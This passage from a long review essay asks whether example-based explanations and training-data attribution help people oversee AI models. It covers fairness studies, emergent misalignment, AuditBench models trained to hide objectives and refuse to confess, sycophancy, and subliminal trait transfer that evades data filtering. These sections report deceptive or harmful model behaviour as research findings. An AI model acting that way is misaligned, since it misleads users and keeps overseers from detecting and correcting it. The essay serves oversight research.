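The charts made people more likely to recognise the model as unfair when it used gender directly, but had no significant effect on recognition when it used the college. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than did those who saw only the predictions, so the charts made decisions less fair even when they helped people notice the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. Some participants who saw a negative bar beside a women's college concluded that the college wasn't good.

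The researchers then told everyone that the model was approving too few women, and told some people in the college conditions which colleges were associated with women. People who saw the charts and learned both facts recognised the proxy bias more often and accepted more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had neither charts nor disclosures, so the disclosures had mostly just undone the harm from the charts.

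Examples might do better. Participants saw applicants one at a time, which made comparison difficult. Even so, one participant overrode a prediction that a woman would repay late, because the model had predicted that a man with the same occupation would repay on time. The participant had to put together this rough matched pair from memory.

For a proxy, one pair is not enough. Suppose the bank's model takes off 0.4 for attending a women's college and has no information about sex. Three profiles with the same income and debt would look like this:

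| Applicant | College | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Women's college | 2.4 | Refuse |
| Man | Mixed college | 2.8 | Approve |
| Woman | Mixed college | 2.8 | Approve |

The first two profiles differ in both sex and college, so an overseer can't tell which one mattered. The third shows that it was the college. The overseer still has to realise that a penalty for these colleges falls almost entirely on women, and someone who thinks they are just bad colleges may consider the penalty reasonable. Examples could help locate the feature, but the overseer would probably still need to be told that it is a proxy for sex. None of the studies described here has tested such a display.

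### Fairness audits in 2025 and 2026

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested showing people that a model is biased with charts of feature contributions instead of similar cases. Their 818 non-expert participants judged models that approve loans. Charts that people understood better made them perceive more bias and trust the models less, which is desirable when the models are biased. But the researchers could also raise trust without changing the model, by changing the chart so that people perceived less bias, so an overseer's trust is a poor guide to whether anyone has fixed the bias.

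Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that detect hate speech. Their explanations scored the words in a comment and did not include examples. To measure bias, they in effect compared matched pairs of comments, swapping words that identify a group, such as "black" and "white", and recording how much the model's confidence changed.

In a small audit, six annotators used explanations for 48 comments to rate how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured bias depended heavily on the explanation method, ranging from 0.43 with the best to −0.08 with the worst. When the researchers used the explanations to choose the fairest of several models automatically, the results were unreliable. Swapping the words in a separate set of comments and measuring the change directly worked better.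 If an auditor can construct matched pairs, an explanation may add little to running the model on them.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to explanation by example. The researchers built a dashboard for checking a system that suggests job vacancies, and tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. One of the dashboard's measures, consistency, is the share of a candidate's nearest neighbours who got the same recommendation. Another is the share of candidates whose recommendation would change if they belonged to a different group. The dashboard showed only totals for each group, to protect candidates' privacy, so participants did not compare individual cases.

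Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked rose only from 40 per cent before to 43 per cent afterwards. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people could spot biases without necessarily understanding the measures. This could be a particular problem with the consistency measure. In the bank example, if the search for neighbours counts sex, the refused woman's two nearest neighbours were also refused, so her consistency is 100 per cent.

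*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, though it didn't test explanations by example either. Forty-eight people decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with advice from a simulated AI, and with that advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured the gap between how often each person denied parole to black and to white candidates. The gap was 27.1 percentage points when people decided alone, 18.8 with the advice, and 14.4 with the advice and the chart.

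However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance alone produces a gap, and a larger one when there are fewer decisions. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would have no bias at all, but would on average show these gaps:

| Condition | Decisions per ethnic group | Gap in the study | Gap from coin tosses |
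|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With advice | 8 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With advice and chart | 16 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly. From the table, however, the unequal numbers appear to be a possible explanation for the whole improvement on this measure. Participants agreed with the AI about equally often with the chart (57 per cent) and without it (59 per cent), and they found the version with the chart harder to use.

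## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Nearly all the user studies so far tested models that choose from a short list of labels. Language models write their output, and most questions people ask them have many acceptable answers. Someone checking a model's label for a hand X-ray can compare it with the labels of similar X-rays in the training data. That check doesn't work for a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with a manager, because the advice has no label, and finding similar advice in the training data would do little to show whether either piece of advice is any good.

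The training data are also much larger. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched more than 160 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, to explain one model's outputs. The data are often secret, too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used a million documents as a stand-in for the unpublished training data of four models, so nobody knows whether the models were trained on the documents it retrieved.

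The worry with the X-rays was a single feature, the hospital's tag, but with a language model it is often a tendency that affects outputs on many subjects. One example is sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model agrees with users whether they are right or wrong, so many of its answers are correct for a wrong reason. An overseer could test for this by changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes with it, but, as with the tag, the overseer has to think of the test first.

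### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have had the most success tracing a disposition to training data with emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) on one narrow subject can make it broadly harmful. In the original experiment, as described in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on matters unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material.

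Bad advice about cars, careers or education has a similar effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that this may happen because the model already has an internal representation of a harmful character, and amplifying that representation is an easy way to fit the new data.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on bad career advice tells someone it's fine to go scuba diving without training. A search for similar cases in the fine-tuning data would find nothing about diving. Training-data attribution could still lead back to the career advice, because it doesn't depend on resemblance. To test whether attribution works, three studies from 2026 ranked the training examples, removed some of them and retrained the model.

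### Ranking the data and retraining

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of bad advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95 per cent of the original model's answers were aligned, but after fine-tuning on career advice, about 45 per cent were misaligned.

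The researchers ranked the training examples with the influence formula, using all ten answers to each question as the target instead of a single answer. They weighted each answer by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, which cancels out what they have in common, such as being in English. The researchers then removed a fifth of the training data and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth.

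| Fifth of the career advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a model trained to recognise harmful text. A separate test used equal amounts of good and bad advice. Given one piece of each, WildGuard scored the bad one as more harmful 99.98 per cent of the time, while the influence ranking put the bad one higher 91.7 per cent of the time. Yet removing data by influence changed the behaviour of the model being trained at least as much as removing it by WildGuard score. How harmful an example looks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much harm it does in training.

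The effects are modest, though. After the researchers removed the most influential fifth of the advice, about 40 per cent of answers were still misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5 per cent of the advice caused at least as much misalignment as fine-tuning on all of it. An overseer who sees the three most influential examples shouldn't conclude that the model would have been aligned without them.

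In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also changed the target of the influence calculation. They observe that calculating influence on a single answer often favours training examples that share the answer's wording. In one test, a fine-tuned model's answer gave violent advice about revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The ordinary influence formula pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

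Their method instead measures influence on a concept such as "evil" or sycophancy. It represents the concept as a direction v in the model's internal activity. If a is the list of activations at some layer, the dot product v · a measures how active the concept is. The influence of training example xᵢ on the concept is then

I(v, xᵢ) = ∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

The researchers also derive two shortcuts that leave out H and most of the gradients. One compares the concept's activity on the training answer with its activity on the answer the model would have given anyway:

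v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

The other uses only v · a(training answer). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 seconds with the first shortcut and 57 seconds with the second.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful or mistaken. A language model then scored how "evil" the models' answers were. Removing the highest-ranked examples before retraining lowered the scores, while keeping only the top 10 to 20 per cent could raise them well above those from the full dataset. The concept method did best on all four datasets. The shortcuts sometimes failed when the bad data were mistakes in maths problems.

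On a real collection of human-written chats, the shortcut that needs the least computation did best. Fine-tuning on all the chats raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the 5 per cent of chats that this shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. These "evil" scores are all very low, so this is weaker evidence about serious misalignment than the results from the artificial datasets.

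The concept method also requires someone to name the concept first. Ranking data by its influence on "evil" can help an overseer who already suspects that trait, but an overseer who hasn't thought of sycophancy won't ask for the data behind it. The concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers have the same limitation.

Reddy and colleagues compared gradients directly, without H. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and measured how similar each example's gradient was to those of the harmful answers that emerged after fine-tuning. Given one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one had the higher similarity 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5 per cent for a Mistral model (chance would give 50 per cent). The Qwen figure is too low for a reviewer to rely on when judging a single example.

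They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They removed the 20 per cent whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses, and trained three small language models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack made each model comply with a harmful request. For comparison, they also had a language model rate the safety of every example and removed the 20 per cent rated least safe.

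| Model | Trained on everything | Removed by reading | Removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The researchers computed the gradients with an even smaller Qwen model, so the ranking was useful for models other than the one that produced it. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings carried over less well. Rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations were negative for career and educational advice. Rankings from separate training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A ranking from another model may be good enough for cleaning a dataset, but an overseer who wants to know why a particular model misbehaves should be more cautious about using one.

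### Whether a reader would see the problem

Retraining can show that a ranking has found training examples that affect the model, but it can't show that a person reading those examples would see what is wrong. These studies give good reason to doubt that a person would.

Paulo and colleagues tried to find out why some examples of bad advice were more influential than others. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed the model's behaviour less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about which property matters. An overseer who sees only three examples probably couldn't explain the ranking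 either, since the researchers couldn't do so with the whole dataset and many retrained models.

The problem is worse with the data that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3, because most of it looks harmless. It contained more Python error messages, simple coding tasks, and arithmetic word problems than the data they kept. They suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". They removed about 188,000 examples, which would take a person more than 500 hours to read at ten seconds each. Even someone who read them all would be unlikely to connect an arithmetic problem about shopping with attacks on the model.

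People often read a few top-ranked examples to see what they share. Kowal and colleagues point out that these readers may disagree, miss patterns or find what they expected to find. To avoid this, the researchers group the training data by topics that another model has learned to recognise, then rank the topics. But they didn't test whether people draw better conclusions from the topics.

The text that influenced a model may not be the text a reader would accept as an explanation. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* found that an influence method was best at identifying text that affected a model's factual answers, while a keyword search was better at finding text that stated the facts. Some of the influential text only strengthened general expectations, such as which names are common. A reader might well prefer the keyword results and mistake them for the source of the model's answer.

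*LoRIF* (2026) evaluates whether the examples it retrieves are useful for human inspection, but it uses a language model as the judge. For one model with 70 billion parameters, the judge strongly preferred the new method's top example in 12 per cent of cases and the older method's in 1 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this measures whether the example is relevant to the query. A relevant example can still mislead the reader about what influenced the model, as the interpretability illusion showed for single neurons.

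### Learning from rewards

Language models also learn through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to a prompt. Each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the model writes its own training examples, an overseer can't inspect them in advance as one could with a fixed dataset.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to see whether attribution could find the cause. The model first learned from ten examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Early in reinforcement learning, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.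 The rewarded rollouts were therefore a cause of the behaviour.

Each attribution method then picked as many rollouts as there were true causes. The table shows the share of correct picks in three training runs.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

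Ranking by the size of the gradient (second row) beat the strong results in the first row in two of the three runs, even though it uses no information about "QZXBT". This is probably because this kind of training compares rollouts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group with equal scores. The bonus made scores differ, which caused larger updates. All the methods had found the steps at which the model was learning something, but they had not identified the rollouts that taught it this behaviour.

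This test recorded only one gradient per training step, so it couldn't distinguish between rollouts within a step. Nautiyal also computed a gradient for each rollout, but the results were unstable. One method scored 0.624 for one model (0.5 is chance), but only 0.526 when the same model wrote new answers. The gradient of the word "QZXBT" alone gave a more consistent signal, but an overseer would have to know about the word already to use it.

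The experiment covers one small model, one training algorithm and one artificial behaviour, so attribution may work better in other settings. A more basic obstacle was that the training logs stored coded fingerprints of the rollouts instead of their text, so an overseer would have had nothing to read even if the ranking had been perfect.

### Judging a model's features from examples

There is better evidence that people can use examples to judge a language model's internal features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

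Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most strongly in a large general collection of text, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They then removed the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as one that promoted language associated with women.

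The table gives results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy in predicting profession among these four groups.

| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
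| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgment worked as well on average as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group, even though gender predicted the label perfectly in the training data. The passages the researchers read came from other text, where many women aren't nurses, and this probably helped them tell gender from profession.

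But the readers were the researchers, who had designed the data so that gender would be the flaw. A blinded reader might have been less ready to call a feature about women irrelevant. The result also depends on having features that people can interpret. When the researchers tried individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. And gender in a biography is still a spurious feature in a classification task, so we can't infer from SHIFT's success whether people could recognise sycophancy in the same way.

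### Searching for a hidden objective

In the 2025 auditing game, three teams used the training data to find a model's hidden objective. The game came closer to testing whether people can find a disposition, but the teams could also examine the model's internals, so it can't show how well they would have done with the data alone.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. When an AI agent audited the models, those trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Demonstrations, such as conversations in which a model flatters its user, contain no passage explaining what the model is learning to do. If the result also holds for human auditors, it supports the worry that explicit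 text made the auditing game too easy.

Developers also seem to prefer searching for evidence to getting a fixed list of neighbours. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning, none of whom had heard of training-data attribution. They then surveyed 31 developers, who tried a mock-up tool for investigating one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. The developers could choose to see one to ten training examples; they chose ten in 64 per cent of cases and never chose fewer than three.

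The developers disagreed about which examples they wanted to see. Some wanted those that would change the output most if removed, while others preferred to see the effect of changing the examples' labels or giving them more weight. Their choices depended on what they already thought had gone wrong, which fits the idea that people use examples mainly to check a suspicion. The researchers didn't test whether the developers' explanations were right. They also started every investigation from a known mistake, which a developer who sees only acceptable answers from a sycophantic language model wouldn't have.

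### Traits that readers can't see in the data

Subliminal learning sets a harder limit on what anyone could learn by reading training examples. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining outputs without showing it the instruction about cats. After training, the student may answer "cat" much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

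If an overseer asked why the student model likes cats, a perfectly accurate list of the training examples responsible would consist of numbers. This is a more serious problem than the hard-to-explain career advice, because an overseer could at least see that the advice was bad.

The effect also occurs with ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text faithfully. The preference for dolphins in a student trained on the paraphrases rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the teacher's love of them. Someone reading the contradictory examples would probably predict the opposite effect. The paper concludes that filtering text for mentions of a trait is not enough, and suggests tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

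But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent when the instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them.

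These results make it less likely that subliminal learning happens by accident in every system, but they don't show that it is rare. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight of the new fine-tuning tasks it tried. The paper also reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance on the task. It is more doubtful that attribution can do the same, since *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably. Even a method that removed the right examples would solve the problem without helping a person see it.

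### Explanations in words

Language models can also explain themselves in words, which most people will find easier to follow than a list of training data. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people catch wrong answers. The study is a useful comparison with the earlier experiments on examples, but it did not test whether people can catch a model relying on the wrong reasons.

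The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions. Each judged eight answers to difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before answering, and half of them were wrong. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

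| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share in the last column, was highest among people who saw no explanation, although the paper says that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. One-sided arguments made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Traces made them accept more correct answers but hardly changed the number of wrong ones. Applying the same formula for d′ as with HIVE gives about 0.16 without an explanation, 0.44 with a one-sided argument, 0.54 with arguments on both sides and 0.57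 with a trace. All of these values are low, but the highest is for traces, which doesn't support the paper's description of them as persuasive without being informative.

Arguments on both sides look like the best option for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting errors. But each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent could easily be chance. Presenting both sides resembles showing neighbours from several classes, which helped physicians doubt wrong predictions about heartbeats.

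People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. They rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, but reasoning traces only 56.5 per cent of the time. Yet DeepSeek R1 had produced the traces while working towards its answers, whereas a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7 per cent correctly, perhaps because traces that are hard to follow more often accompany wrong answers.

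## How oversight tools can use examples

Besides changing the kind of explanation they show, designers who want to help overseers can introduce people to a model before they rely on it, show them evidence against an output, or make an output easier to check. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mainly by measuring how people handle a model's wrong answers. None of the four main studies planted a wrong reason and checked whether people found it, so applying their results to a case like the hospital tag takes some guesswork.

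### Getting to know a model through its neighbours

In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) built a tool for therapists who assess how well people move after a stroke. A neural network rates videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Sixteen therapists used two versions of the tool. One showed the network's output and a chart of the three most important features. The other also showed a map of the nearest training cases (five by default), with each patient's condition, the network's performance and how much therapists had agreed about the case.

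For each version, a therapist judged eight cases, first alone and then with the network. The network was wrong on half of the cases. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| | Features only: alone | Features only: with network | Neighbours too: alone | Neighbours too: with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 84 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| Network wrong | 79 | 68 | 86 | 79 |
| All cases | 81 | 78 | 86 | 84 |

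When the network was wrong, the therapists' scores fell by 11 points with features only and by 7 points with neighbours. The two falls are hard to compare because in the neighbours condition they had already scored 7 points higher before seeing any output.

In the paper's count of decisions, therapists made almost the same share of errors with neighbours as with features only. They accepted wrong outputs in 4.9 per cent of all decisions with neighbours and 5.6 per cent with features only, and they rejected correct outputs in 5.6 per cent with both. With 16 people judging eight cases each, a gap of 0.7 points is about one decision. The paper's discussion puts the gain in right decisions at 2.7 points, but its table gives 0.7. Therapists took 45 seconds per case with neighbours and 60 seconds without, so the neighbours didn't slow them down.

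Lee and colleagues meant the neighbours to introduce therapists to the network, but they describe no separate practice session, so we can't learn from their study what practice before deployment would achieve. They also used the network's first layer to find the neighbours, so the neighbours may reflect little of what the later layers did with each movement.

### Teaching people where a model fails

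*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) centers its experiment on a separate practice session. The method looks for regions of similar cases in which either the person or the AI does better throughout. It then picks the few examples whose regions would most improve the joint result. With each example, the learner also sees two contrasting cases near the edge of the region, one where the AI is the better choice and one where the person is.

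The researchers tested this on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others. Workers in the main group answered nine practice questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, the contrasting cases and some typical words from the region. They then wrote a lesson about when to trust the AI.

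In the test that followed, they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. The AI's answers were right for seven of the questions. A second group practised with examples chosen and highlighted by LIME, a feature-attribution method. A third had no practice but could see the AI's answers during the test.

The paper reports how often people handed over questions and how well the AI's answers to those questions scored. The two middle columns below are derived from those figures, assuming the AI's wrong answers scored zero. The last column shows how closely the final answers matched the correct wording, on a scale of 0 to 100.

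| Group | Handed over when the AI was right | Handed over when the AI was wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with contrasting cases | 60% | 51% | 58.2 |
| Those of them who wrote accurate lessons | 61% | 47% | 62.8 |
| Taught with LIME | 47% | 44% | 52.9 |
| Not taught, saw the AI's answers | 61% | 39% | 57.6 |

Taught workers kept for themselves about 40 per cent of the questions the AI would have got right, and handed it about half of those it would have got wrong. They did about as well overall as the untaught group, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The teaching doubled the cost, from $3 for 10 minutes to $6 for 20.

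In the main group, 25 of 50 people wrote accurate lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. People who wrote accurate lessons tended to score better, though careful workers might have done better anyway. Even those with accurate lessons often ignored their notes, which were on the screen throughout the test.

The workers learned where the AI failed, which is more general than spotting a single wrong answer, but they didn't learn the reasons behind its answers. For the hand X-rays, this kind of teaching could do harm. At the hospital that tags only young children, the network is nearly always right about tagged X-rays, so the best lesson by this method's standard would be to trust the network whenever the tag is present.

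### Showing evidence against an output

Seeing similar heartbeats from other classes helped physicians doubt wrong predictions, but constantly showing people contrary evidence may make them tire of it or reject good outputs. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI should choose its evidence according to how much the user trusts the AI, though it used written arguments instead of examples.

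Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, deciding first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

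The AI then gave an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers tested this with a real language model as well, with 30 people in each group. The figures again cover cases where the person first disagreed with the AI:

| | No arguments | Arguments matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
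| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decision correct, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People therefore became better at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Showing arguments on every case worked less well. Supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate, and when the AI was overconfident, counterarguments left highly trusting people worse off than no arguments at all.

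A hospital would find this hard to copy. Users have to rate their trust in the AI after every case, and attempts to infer trust from their past decisions worked poorly. Radiologists also rarely learn the correct answer straight away. Choosing supporting or contrary examples according to trust in the same way remains untested. It would probably help most with wrong answers, since a reason to doubt "pre-puberty" would normally concern the bones rather than the tag. To draw attention to the tag, the contrary example would have to show a hand of similar maturity without one.

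### Making mistakes cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people accept wrong outputs partly because checking them is too much work. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people in total, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

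The path clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions on the hardest mazes. It made no difference on easy mazes, and any reduction on medium ones was too uncertain to rely on. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but didn't help, presumably because following them was slow. Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

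The studies focused on wrong suggestions that people accepted, not correct ones that they rejected. But people were more accurate on the hardest mazes when they saw the highlighted path, so any extra rejections of correct suggestions didn't cancel out the benefit.

A path through a wall proves the suggestion wrong, but a poor match between two X-rays only gives reason to doubt it. A tool could still reduce the work by lining up the hands and placing matching bones side by side. Bonuses would help less with catching wrong reasons. A reviewer paid for correct answers would earn the bonus by accepting the suggestion for every tagged X-ray of a young child, and would gain nothing by asking about the tag.

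### A review procedure for the X-ray classifier

The procedure proposed below draws on findings from several studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for deciding whether a hospital should use the network, not for checking each output.

1. Sort a few thousand X-rays into about 20 groups by the activations of the network's last hidden layer, and open three from each group. Include groups where every output is correct, because outputs that rest on the tag usually are.
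2. Show each X-ray's five nearest neighbours in the same representation, with the true label and the network's output for each, so that the reviewer can see how often the network fails on such cases.
3. Add two or three X-rays of hands with the same true label but a different output from the network. Choose them by age and sex from the patients' records, because the network's own representation could place an untagged hand far from a tagged one.
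4. Ask the reviewer to write down what feature the network may be using and what should happen if it is, such as "adding the tag will change the output to pre-puberty".
5. Test this by editing. Paste the tag onto 20 X-rays of older hands and count how many outputs change to "pre-puberty", then do the same with a blank patch of the same size. Also erase the tag from X-rays that have it.

Grouping the X-rays first improves the odds of finding a rare signal. If 1 per cent of the X-rays carry the tag, a random sample of 60 would include at least one tagged X-ray about 45 per cent of the time. If the network relies on the tag so heavily that tagged X-rays make up 60 per cent of one group, a sample of three from that group would include at least one about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). If the network scatters the tagged X-rays across all the groups, grouping helps very little, but in that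 case the network probably relies on the tag less. At the therapists' pace of 45 seconds per case, 60 X-rays would take 45 minutes.

Twenty edits are enough to detect strong reliance if six or more changes in the network's output count as a sign of it. The hand X-ray study set limits of at most 10 per cent of edits changing the output for a sound network and at least 85 per cent for a flawed one. A network at the 10 per cent limit would reach six changes in only about 1 per cent of tests, while one at the 85 per cent limit would average 17 changes. Moderate reliance is harder to detect, because a network whose output changes after 30 per cent of edits would fall short of six changes in about 42 per cent of tests.

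The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. A reviewer who tests 20 unrelated suspicions has about a 20 per cent chance of wrongly blaming a sound network at least once, so any positive result needs repeating on new X-rays.

The closest tool that researchers have tested is the one for heartbeats in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. It showed users an input's neighbours from a hidden layer and gave them an editor for changing the input. Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test specific ideas about the network, but they usually didn't use it when the neighbours agreed with one another, because they saw nothing to check. Neighbours of a tagged X-ray would agree almost perfectly, so the tool should require the reviewer to make some edits even when everything looks fine.

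An X-ray editor needs to let the reviewer paste, erase and blur any part of the image. The heartbeat editor could only change the shape of the beat, and an X-ray editor that could only change bones would be useless for testing the tag's effect.

The procedure would probably miss a signal that people can't see, such as compression artefacts, unless someone thought of it independently. If the hospital had tagged every young hand, the third step would find no untagged ones, though the edits would still work. A proper trial would give reviewers sound and flawed networks without saying which were which, and count how many sound ones they rejected.

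### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

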